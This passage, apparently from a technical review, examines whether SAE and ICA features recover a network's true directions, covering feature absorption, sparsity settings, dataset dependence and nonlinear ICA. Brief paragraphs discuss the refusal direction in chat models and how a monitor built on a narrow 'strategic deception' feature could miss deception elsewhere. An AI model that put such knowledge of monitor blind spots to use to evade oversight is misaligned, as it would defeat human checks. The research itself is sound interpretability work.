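The two dictionaries have the same size and the same error, so only the sparsity of their codes can distinguish them. For a text about a dog, the first uses two active features whose coefficients add up to 2. The second uses one, the merged direction, with coefficient $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. For other animals, both use one feature with coefficient 1. An SAE that limits the number of active features or penalises the sum of their coefficients (an L1 penalty) does at least as well with the merged direction, and usually better. With that direction, the "animal" feature responds to every animal except dogs.

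SAEs can favor merged features even when the sources are not nested. In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on a toy dataset with two pairs of sources, in which each input contained one source from each pair at equal strength. The SAEs learned a feature for each of the four combinations, and these "composed" features seemed to be invented. If we draw each pair as the two ends of an axis, the inputs are the corners of a square. At strength $A$, representing an input with separate features takes coefficients that add up to $2A$, while a single feature for the combination needs a coefficient of only $\sqrt2A$.

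A commenter argued that the SAEs had followed the data's principal directions, which lay 45 degrees from the axes the researchers had intended, and the researchers agreed that they had mislabelled the true features. This explanation is right if some corners are more common than their neighbours, because any correlation between two coordinates of equal variance puts the principal directions at exactly 45 degrees. If all four corners are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction and only sparsity favours the diagonals. As with the two fair coins, ICA and the search for sparse coordinates then return different axes.

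### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty on four perpendicular sources in 50 dimensions. When the sources were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one source, the child, active only when another, the parent, was also active. The parent's feature now stayed off whenever the child was active, and the child's feature pointed along the sum of the parent's and child's directions. They call this *feature absorption* because the child's feature has absorbed the parent's direction.

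They also proved that the penalty rewards it. Let the dog feature point along $d + \delta a$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and let the animal feature have coefficient $1 - \delta$ on texts about dogs. The sum is

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (d + \delta a) = a + d,$$

so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Their proof counts the dog coefficient as 1 however long its direction is, but the result survives if directions must have unit length. The coefficients then add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. The hierarchical recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues left the child's direction undetermined in the same way. Here the data allow a whole range of directions and the training objective picks one end of it.

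Exact reconstruction needs the animal source to be at least $\delta$ times as strong as the dog source on every text about dogs. Otherwise the dog feature adds too much "animal", and the animal feature can't subtract the excess because coefficients can't be negative. Varied strengths should therefore limit absorption, and in the toy model they did. When the parent's strength varied, an input with both sources at strength 1 got coefficients of 0.22 for the parent and 1.27 for the child. Both coefficients fit $\delta \approx 0.78$, since $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$ and $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature turned off completely.

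Imperfect nesting also weakened absorption without removing it. Chanin and colleagues let the child appear without its parent 5% of the time and still found a slight tilt. Let $\mu$ be the weight of the L1 penalty, $p$ the frequency of child and parent together, and $q$ the frequency of the child alone. A small tilt $\delta$ lowers the penalty by about $\mu p\delta$ and raises the error by about $q\delta^2$, so the best tilt is roughly $\mu p/(2q)$. With $p = 19q$, this is $9.5\mu$. The tilt therefore disappears as the penalty shrinks, whereas with perfect nesting any penalty leads to full absorption if strengths are constant.

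Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a concept with known labels, the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and compared each SAE's features with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations. No SAE feature did as well as the probe. One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with "s" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature that responds to variants of "short" activated instead.

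The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the feature was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature. Removing it hurt Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did, but had no significant effect once the probe's direction was taken out of it. This is good evidence that the network uses the "starts with S" direction on "short", and that the SAE included that direction in the "short" feature instead of the main one.

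Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK designs on other models, and was more frequent in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely off and a single feature clearly takes over. It also leaves out layers after 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

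They distinguish absorption from ordinary feature splitting. As an example of splitting, one SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". An analyst can find both and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks general in its strongest examples, and its exceptions follow no rule that a reader would guess.

### Too few active features

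Correlated sources can still occur in every combination if they are not nested, so the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes can apply to them. Those theorems assume that the analyst knows how many sources are active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests what happens when the analyst gets this number wrong. The paper uses L0 to mean the average number of active features per input.

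Their smallest toy model has five perpendicular sources, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One source is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because the limit applies to the average over a batch of inputs. The features for the other four sources each picked up a component of the first source's direction. When they made the correlations negative, the components became negative too. They suggest that a feature for French poetry could therefore contain a bit of "not Harry Potter", because the two subjects rarely appear together.

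Mixing reduces the reconstruction error because one feature has to represent two concepts. Suppose that "bread" appears in half of the inputs that contain "butter", that the two concepts have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and that the SAE can use only one feature for these inputs. If that feature points along "butter", the average squared error is 0.5. If it tilts 32 degrees towards "bread", the error falls to 0.19.

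In a larger toy model with 50 correlated sources and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with the right L0 again recovered every direction. At an L0 of 5 all of its features were mixtures, while at 18 many were still correct. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to five active features. Researchers commonly rank SAE designs by their error at a given sparsity, which here would put the SAE with mixed features above the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it.

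The starting L0 also matters. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. This suggests that mixtures are a local minimum that is hard to escape during training.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of feature directions to guide the choice of L0, since features that share mixed-in components point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this average is lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises sharply once L0 drops below about 200. The features were also best at picking out labelled concepts near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so they recommend using the measure to rule out values that are clearly too low rather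 than to find an exact optimum.

This partly answers the complaint that nobody can check the sparsity setting on which the atomic theory depends. It also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the gap in their general "a" feature closed at $k = 128$. But it does not remove absorption, because on texts about dogs, a limit of two active features leaves the dictionaries $\{a, d\}$ and $\{a, (a+d)/\sqrt2\}$ tied.

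### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The results so far come from particular toy models, but Dorrell derives a rule that holds whatever process generated the data. It says that an optimal dictionary has no feature that is active only when another is. The derivation uses the L1 objective with non-negative coefficients and unit-length directions, and assumes each input gets its best possible code rather than one computed by an encoder. At an optimum, no small change to the code can lower the loss, which limits how any two features can relate.

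We can subtract a small fraction of the child's coefficient from the parent's on every input and tilt the child's direction towards the parent's to make up the difference. If the child is active only when the parent is, the parent's coefficient never falls below zero, so the change is allowed and lowers the penalty. If the child is sometimes active alone, the subtraction would make the parent's coefficient negative on those inputs, and the lower penalty elsewhere may not outweigh the added loss.

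For a pair of features $i$ and $j$ that are sometimes off together, the condition reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{\text{largest value of } z_j \text{ while feature } i \text{ is off}}{\text{average of } z_j \text{ over all inputs}},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their directions and $z_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. A feature that is on at constant strength for 5% of inputs, and at least once while feature $i$ is off, has 20 on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is never more than 2, so such a pair passes at any angle. If feature $j$ is never on while feature $i$ is off, the right-hand side is 0, and the pair fails unless the two directions are identical. "Animal" and "dog" as separate features therefore cannot both appear in an optimal dictionary, even if the network represents them along perpendicular directions.

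The full condition covers all features at once, so a dictionary can pass every pairwise test and still fail it. We normalise each code by dividing every coefficient by its average and subtracting 1, so that a feature that is off has the value $-1$. For every feature $i$, the list of values $-\cos\theta_{ij}$ must lie in the *convex hull* of the normalised codes from inputs on which $i$ is off, meaning that some weighted average of those codes equals the list.

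Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making features mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with "labrador", "poodle" and so on, at most one of which is on at a time. Absorption keeps a "dog" feature but limits it to dogs without a feature of their own. In the earlier example, the absorbed pair has a cosine of 0.71, so the left-hand side is 0.29. The right-hand side is at least 1, because each feature is on only while the other is off. Dorrell also shows that mutually exclusive features with perpendicular directions are always stable if some inputs contain none of them.

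Leaving a child concept out of the dictionary also distorts the parent's direction. If the dictionary has a "dog" feature but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction includes part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two are perpendicular. The direction of a broad feature therefore depends on which narrower concepts the dictionary has room for.

The conditions can hold even when features are quite correlated, as long as the other features still reach the extremes of their ranges when any one feature is off. Dorrell calls a version of this property range independence. It is much weaker than the independence that Comon's theorem needs, but it does exclude strict nesting.

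### A test on trained SAEs

Dorrell then checked the conditions on a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with web text. Among the 3,700 features active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs broke the pairwise condition. He could test only a sample of larger sets, of up to 100 features, and these also passed. Other broad English datasets produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did.

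The violations on new data were hierarchies that were absent from the SAE's training data. For example, one feature responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, this feature is active so often that an ordinary grammatical feature is active only when it is. On the web text, such grammatical features were nearly always active without the foreign-word feature (2,115 of 2,129 activations in one case).

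He also applied the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2, using the same text.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Pairs that break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (trained here) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Violations become more common with distance in the earlier layers, but the pattern is uneven. At layer 6, one parent feature accounts for 18 of the 22 failures. At layer 10, only three pairs fail, even though the SAE reconstructs worse than a constant guess. The test can therefore miss a badly fitting dictionary. A single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough for a pair to pass.

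The conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so an SAE that meets them on its training data may still be far from optimal. Meeting them also does not show whether GPT-2 represents hierarchies, because an optimal dictionary has to break hierarchies up even if the network keeps them. An analyst who finds no nested features in an L1 SAE has therefore learned about the penalty rather than about GPT-2. This is a specific form of the circularity argument. A failure on new data is more informative, because it suggests that the learned features no longer describe those activations well.

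### What hierarchical designs assume

Several designs try to keep parents and children separate. Each of them replaces independence with another assumption.

*Nested dictionaries* order the features into groups, each containing the one before it. Every group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their errors. Bart Bussmann and co-authors proposed an SAE of this type in 2025, and Tang and colleagues write the family's loss as a weighted sum of errors at several sparsity levels. Suppose the first group contains only the "animal" feature. If the dog feature has absorbed "animal", nothing in the first group is active on texts about dogs, and its squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a true "animal" feature. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59 times the penalty weight, so at any ordinary weight it no longer lowers the total loss.

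But the first group's best direction isn't exactly $a$. If half of all animal texts are about dogs and the rest contain only the "animal" source, the direction with the lowest error tilts 32 degrees towards "dog". With ten equally common kinds of animal, each with its own perpendicular direction, it lies 18 degrees from $a$. Nested dictionaries also rely on the assumption that general concepts reconstruct the most on their own. If a general concept contributes little to the activations, this design would put it in a late group, where it isn't protected.

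*Group sparsity* builds the hierarchy into the penalty. Chanin and colleagues name it, together with a related method called hierarchical sparse coding, as a possible remedy they had not tried. A simple version for two features charges

$$\sqrt{z_{\text{animal}}^2 + z_{\text{dog}}^2} + z_{\text{dog}}.$$

For a text about a dog, the penalty is $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$ for separate features and $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ for the fully merged feature, so separate features are now preferred. Partial absorption lowers the penalty further, to a minimum of about 2.30 when the dog direction contains 0.31 of the animal direction, a tilt of 17 degrees. The analyst also has to specify which feature is the parent, so finding that parent in the result would be weak evidence that the network has it.

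Another approach, by Valérie Costa and co-authors, computes the SAE's codes with matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time. This helps when a child's direction overlaps its parent's, because the SAE picks the second feature to fit only what the first left unexplained. Matching pursuit doesn't distinguish between the two dictionaries in the example, since both rebuild every text exactly in at most two steps.

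Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which fixes some learned features to directions that the analyst already knows, and report that it recovers more of the sources in synthetic data. In the animal and dog example, anchoring the parent would not rule out the dictionary $\{a, (a+d)/\sqrt2\}$, which already contains $a$. The analyst would have to know the direction for "dog" apart from "animal", which the activations alone do not determine when both sources always have strength 1.

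## Do the axes belong to the network or to its input data?

A layer's activations depend on the network's weights and inputs. An MLP's architecture singles out its neurons as axes, whatever the input text. ICA and SAEs instead fit their directions to a sample of activations, so a new sample can give new directions even if the weights haven't changed. Those directions could reflect the network or the texts in the sample.

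Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as the animal's size, furriness and tail length. Its second half draws the animal from those numbers alone. An analyst requests 1,000 species and collects activations from the second half. If each species always gives the same fifty numbers, the activations are 1,000 points. A dictionary with one direction per species rebuilds every point with a single active feature, while a dictionary of the fifty variables needs up to fifty non-zero coefficients per point. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and 1,000 features would therefore learn one feature per species. If no two species lie in the same direction, the data determine this dictionary uniquely.

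The dictionary correctly describes the sample, since the choice of species generated it, but the second half of the network never computes with species. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. An analyst who counted 1,000 meaningful features in a fifty-dimensional space might also wrongly conclude that the network was storing 1,000 units in superposition.

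Now suppose the analyst requests invented animals whose fifty variables are independent and include at most one Gaussian. If the layer records each variable along its own direction, Comon's theorem applies, and ICA returns the directions for size, furriness and the other variables. The axes have changed even though the network's weights have not.

An SAE may be less misleading on a language model than on this network, because a language model does many unrelated things. The variables for drawing animals would be zero on most texts, which makes them sparse across a broad corpus. An SAE with a limited dictionary would also save space by learning fifty variables instead of 1,000 species, though saving space matters less as the dictionary grows.

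The claim that a basis is real can therefore mean at least three things:

- *It describes the inputs.* The directions follow variables in the texts, and many networks that read those texts would show them.
- *It describes the learned representation.* Training arranged the activations along these directions, so they should be missing from an untrained network and should not depend on one corpus.
- *Later layers use it.* The rest of the network computes with the activation's coordinates along these directions.

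In the example, the species features describe only the inputs, whereas the fifty variables also describe what the network learned and what its later layers use.

### Untrained networks

If training arranges activations along meaningful directions, SAEs should find few interpretable features in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three untrained versions: one with the weights from before training, one with random weights matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of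 every token's embedding, so no token had a consistent vector.

For each SAE, a language model's descriptions of 100 features were scored. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and untrained versions was wider on small models, which agrees with a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and co-authors that found such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

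The features of the trained and untrained models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the untrained models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores, but it mostly reflects the input.

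They suggest that SAEs may work on untrained networks because the inputs are already sparse combinations of fixed directions and random layers preserve that structure. If $x = Dz$ plus some noise, then a layer with weights $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$ plus transformed noise, which is the same model with a new dictionary, $WD$. If $W$ is invertible, $WD$ has the same spark as $D$, so the uniqueness theorems apply to both dictionaries or to neither. In that case, the network has only moved the input's axes to new positions.

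Alternatively, random layers may make data look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues passed sparse toy data and matching Gaussian data through a random two-layer MLP. SAEs could describe the sparse data with far sparser codes than the Gaussian data before the MLP, but the difference was small after it. A good sparse fit to a layer's activations is therefore weaker evidence of sparse sources in the inputs than it first appears. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in real transformers.

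An appendix to *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison with other tests on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The SAEs from the trained model did only slightly better than those from the random model on descriptions, but clearly better at picking out labelled concepts with a few features. They were also better at removing an unwanted signal, such as gender, from a classifier meant to detect professions. Part of this advantage is unrelated to axes, because the trained activations contained more usable information. A classifier with access to the whole activation was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so much of the information about such labels survives even in a network that has learned nothing.

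Reproducibility separates the two cases better, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2. Language may also make them unusually hard to tell apart. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs on trained transformers found much more meaningful structure than SAEs on random ones. They suggest that rare words correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data.

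### The same network on different texts

A basis that describes the learned representation should not depend heavily on which texts the analyst chose. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on the Pile, a general corpus, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

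On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE 75%. The difference was much larger for the direction associated with refusal. Andy Arditi and co-authors had reported that a single direction mediates whether chat models refuse a request, and that it can be estimated by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. When Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from a few SAE features, they needed more than 32 from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

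They also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen, from before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. For this direction, the corpus mattered more than the version of the network. But the two versions are closely related, and Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE in each condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed.

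The network could have the direction even though an SAE trained on the Pile misses it, because harmful requests are rare in the Pile and a dictionary of limited size gains little from using a feature for them. A LessWrong post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, treats omissions of this kind as acceptable. It raises a different concern, that an SAE might return a feature only because a concept is common in the texts used to train the SAE. For example, if a language model is trained without Wikipedia and an SAE is then trained on its activations on Wikipedia articles, the SAE might well find a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model had no chance to learn that format.

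In the post's other example, an SAE trained on a model's activations during strategy games might return a feature for strategic deception. If the deception in those games came from a broader direction for power dynamics, a monitor based on the narrower feature would miss deception in other settings.

Overlap between features found on different corpora is some evidence that the axes belong to the network, but it is not conclusive. Peng and colleagues' SAEs shared many features across corpora, but two corpora of English text have much structure in common, so the shared features could still come from the language. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it could come from missing features or spurious ones. Dorrell found that a GPT-2 SAE violates its own optimality conditions on French text and code, which fits either explanation.

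*FaithfulSAE* (2025) aims to train SAEs without any external dataset. Text generated by the network would be a natural substitute, since the weights determine its distribution. Using it would remove the analyst's choice of corpus but not the influence of the training data, whose statistics the generated text imitates.

### The case against using activations alone

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an early 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more general argument. Methods that analyse only one layer's activations find directions that explain the statistics of those activations, and the post argues that these often won't match the directions the network uses in its computation.

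One of its examples is a version of the earlier one with colours and shapes, in which a sparse dictionary gives each combination its own feature, although later layers may still read colour and shape separately. No adjustment of the method can prevent this mismatch. Suppose two networks have identical first halves, so that their activations there agree on every input, but the second half of one reads colour and shape, while the second half of the other has a unit for each combination. Any method that receives only those activations must return the same dictionary for both networks, and that dictionary describes the computation of at most one of them.

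The same problem can arise without any concepts. Suppose a layer approximates $x^2$ with ten ReLU units, as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation of the ten units and $w$ the weights that read it. Changes to $h$ in the nine directions perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the output. Yet as $x$ varies, $h$ traces a bent path through activation space. An SAE or principal component analysis would divide up that path, and there is no reason to expect either to pick out $w$. As one commenter noted, the direction is easy to find with information from outside the layer, because $w$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $h$. It is harder to find when a layer computes thousands of such functions on overlapping sets of neurons.

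Some commenters objected that these mistakes are harmless. If a dictionary has features for red squares and red circles, an analyst can add up their effects to get the effect of red. One of the post's defenders replied that an analyst can do the same with the layer's stored coordinates, which reconstruct the activations perfectly. If combining features afterwards were good enough, nobody would need an SAE. The stronger objection is that activation statistics may still be a good guide. Training adapts the weights to the statistics of the data, so the directions that later layers use may often be the ones that describe the activations. The reply in the comments was to concede that the argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

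### Changing the activations

To go beyond statistics, an analyst can intervene by changing an activation along a feature's direction, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. If the output does not change, later layers probably do not use the direction, at least on those inputs.

A successful intervention is harder to interpret. In the animal example, suppose that bears are large and furry, and that the analyst adds the "bear" direction to an activation. The drawing becomes larger and furrier, and so more like a bear. This is the result the analyst would expect from the label, even though the network uses only size and furriness. Adding any direction that overlaps with one the network uses will have some effect.

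Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose dictionaries stayed at random values. Their test edits the SAE code of a word such as "Paris" by replacing some coefficients with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The fully trained SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher sparsity settings, and those with random dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62. A trained mask selects which coefficients to replace, and a flexible enough mask can build a useful edit from directions that mean little on their own. Successful edits therefore show that the features span directions the network uses, but not that each feature is one of them.

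It would be better to compare how simple each description makes the later computation. The Apollo post suggests drawing each feature as a node, linking it to the later features it helps to compute, and preferring the dictionary whose graph has the fewest links. If each of the fifty variables controls one aspect of a drawing, the graph for the second half of the animal network has fifty links. With 1,000 species features that each affect all fifty aspects, it would have 50,000.

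*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a different test, in which someone must distinguish five SAE features from five made-up directions with similar properties, using the model's weights and perhaps one prompt but not the dataset. This is possible in toy models of superposition, where the weights visibly line up with the stored directions. If it were also possible in a language model, that would be good evidence that the features belong to the network.

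Peng and colleagues use "atoms" for directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct the activations, while the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the word for directions with a specific function in the model. An atom in the first sense might have no such function, so Peng and colleagues' recovery theorems do not show that later layers use these atoms.

### Dictionaries trained on the network's outputs

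The training objective can also include the effect on later layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small to preserve the model's predictions. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network with its weights frozen. The loss was the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, plus an L1 penalty on the code. A second version also penalised differences in the activations of later layers. The table compares three SAEs that raise GPT-2's prediction loss by similar amounts.

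| What the SAE learns to preserve | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needs at least about twice as many active features to predict equally well. Much of what it reconstructs therefore matters little to GPT-2's output. This is what one would expect if the SAE also captures structure in the texts that the network does not use.

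But the SAEs that preserved only the outputs learned quite different features when trained from different random seeds. They also changed the activations of later layers much more than the standard SAE did, so the network was reaching similar predictions by a different route, possibly one that GPT-2 does not normally use. Preserving the outputs is therefore not enough to identify the directions that the original computation uses.

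Penalising changes in later activations made the features similar across seeds again, but slightly less sparse. This version is the best compromise of the three, but later activations also contain structure from the inputs, so the penalty could bring back some of the features the method was meant to exclude.

Newer methods use more of the network but have related limits. *Transcoders* predict an MLP's output from its input, and *crosscoders* learn one set of features for several layers. A commenter on the Apollo post argued that if the inputs lie on a curve and an MLP merely rotates it, both methods would still cut the curve into pieces, although the network makes no use of its shape. The respondent agreed that the basic versions have this problem. Lucy Farnik and co-authors introduced Jacobian SAEs in 2025 to make the computation between features sparse as well as the activations. Apollo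 Research was trying to split the weights into simple parts without decomposing the activations first.

The weights might fix which directions the network uses, but even with a perfect decomposition of them, an analyst would still need the data to find out what those directions stand for. Another commenter imagined a classifier that separates A from B and noted that an analyst cannot tell from its weights whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

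## Why recovery depends on a linear representation

Every recovery theorem so far assumes that each source contributes to the data along a fixed direction and that these contributions add up. A language model applies many nonlinear steps between the words of a text and the activations of a deep layer, so we can't assume this holds for those activations. If the activations depend nonlinearly on the sources, independence and non-Gaussianity are no longer enough to recover the sources.

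### Two ways to build false sources

Nonlinear ICA replaces $x = As$ with

$$x = f(s),$$

where $f$ is a smooth, invertible function and the sources are still independent. Some extra ambiguity is unavoidable. If two sources are independent, so are their cubes, so the best one could hope for is each source up to a function of that source alone. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing restricts $f$, there are always infinitely many solutions. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe two kinds of solution that miss even the weaker goal, because their components mix the sources together.

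The first goes back to Darmois, who also helped to prove the theorem behind linear ICA. It uses the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) of a variable, which gives the probability that the variable is at most a given value. Putting a continuous variable through its own CDF gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1. The construction does this to one recording at a time:

1. The first component is $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$.
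2. The second is $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$, the CDF of the second recording among data points that share the same first recording.
3. Each later component conditions on all the earlier recordings in the same way.

Whatever the value of $x_1$, the second component is uniform, so the first carries no information about it.

For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the recordings be $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$. When the sum is below 1, the construction gives

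$$y_1 = \tfrac12(s_1+s_2)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The first component depends only on the sum of the sources, and the second is the first source's share of that sum. A similar formula covers sums above 1. Source values of $(0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.2)$ both give $y_1 = 0.32$. The two components are exactly independent and determine the recordings, but neither is a source. Linear ICA would recover the sources from the same data, so the false solution appears only because we allowed nonlinear unmixing.

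The construction also works on data that never had independent sources. Taking the recordings in a different order or transforming the data first gives different components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd result that any observed variable could count as an independent component. With linear ICA, an analyst can check whether the output is independent, and for some data no rotation passes. This check is no safeguard in unrestricted nonlinear ICA, because some solution always passes.

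The second construction turns a correct solution into an incorrect one. It makes each source Gaussian by applying the source's own CDF and then the inverse of the Gaussian CDF, rotates the Gaussians, and reverses the first step. For the uniform sources, the values $(0.9, 0.5)$ become the Gaussian values $(1.28, 0)$. A 45-degree rotation gives $(0.91, -0.91)$, and mapping back gives $(0.82, 0.18)$. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of the Gaussians, so the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the original sources, and we can't tell the two apart with any amount of data.

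Linear ICA can recover non-Gaussian sources because an invertible linear map can't make them jointly Gaussian. A nonlinear map can do this to any continuous independent sources, and rotating the result then gives other independent sources that fit the data equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) concludes that in the nonlinear case, independence is not sufficient under any assumption about the sources' individual distributions, including non-Gaussianity.

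### Disentanglement without labels

Machine learning researchers met this problem when they tried to train *disentangled* networks, in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as the colour or position of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the models and the data.

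They also found in experiments that the training methods produced the properties their losses rewarded, but it did not seem possible to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Greater disentanglement did not seem to reduce the data needed for later tasks either. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Ordinary training could still happen to favour the right solution despite an impossibility proof, but in these tests it did not do so reliably.

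Variational autoencoders, a common tool for this task, usually assume Gaussian hidden variables, which brings back the rotation problem even when the mapping from hidden variables to data is linear.

### Extra information that rules out the false sources

Both constructions treat the data points as separate draws from one distribution. If the data have an order or come in groups, that structure can help distinguish the false sources from the true ones.

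Suppose that the sources change over time, and that their Gaussian versions $z_1$ and $z_2$ have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own values one step later. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

At any one moment, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent. But the correlation between $y_1$ now and $y_2$ one step later is $\tfrac12(0.1 - 0.9) = -0.4$, while the true sources have no such correlation. If both sources had the same correlation over time, this value would be zero, so the sources have to differ in how they change. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes a 2016 method based on such temporal structure as his first nonlinear ICA method with a proof that it recovers the sources.

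Class labels work in a similar way. If $z_1$ has variance 4 in one class of data and 1 in another, while $z_2$ always has variance 1, the same rotation gives a covariance of $-1.5$ in the first class and zero in the second. Gresele and colleagues list such results for time stamps, class labels and labels for the data-collection environment. These results all assume that the sources are independent given the label. A second, noisy view of the same sources can also help.

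Gresele and colleagues propose restricting the mixing function instead, by assuming that each source's influence on the recordings is perpendicular to every other source's. In the example with sums and differences, the first source pushes the recordings along $(1,1)$ and the second along $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular. The false components generally push them in directions that aren't perpendicular, so the assumption rules them out. It rules out many other false solutions too, but it doesn't fully guarantee recovery, and real mixing functions may not satisfy it.

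### What a sparse dictionary assumes

A standard SAE uses none of this extra information, since it treats each token's activation as a separate draw and has no labels. It avoids the false solutions because it considers only linear combinations of fixed directions, $x = Dz$. The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes make the same restriction.

Sparsity alone cannot replace a linear representation. Gresele and colleagues note that for independent samples, no assumption about the joint distribution of the sources is enough to identify them under unrestricted mixing. Their setting has smooth densities, which excludes sources that are exactly zero on most inputs. Such sources would leave structure in the data even after nonlinear mixing. For instance, if only one source is active at a time, the data lie on separate curves that meet at a point. But an SAE reconstructs vectors from straight directions,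 so it would use several features to represent each curve.

Only the overall map from the sources to the activation needs to be linear, not each step within it, as in the pipeline of Klindt and colleagues. We have some reason to expect training to produce a linear map, because the last step of most networks is linear.

### Why last layers agree up to a linear map

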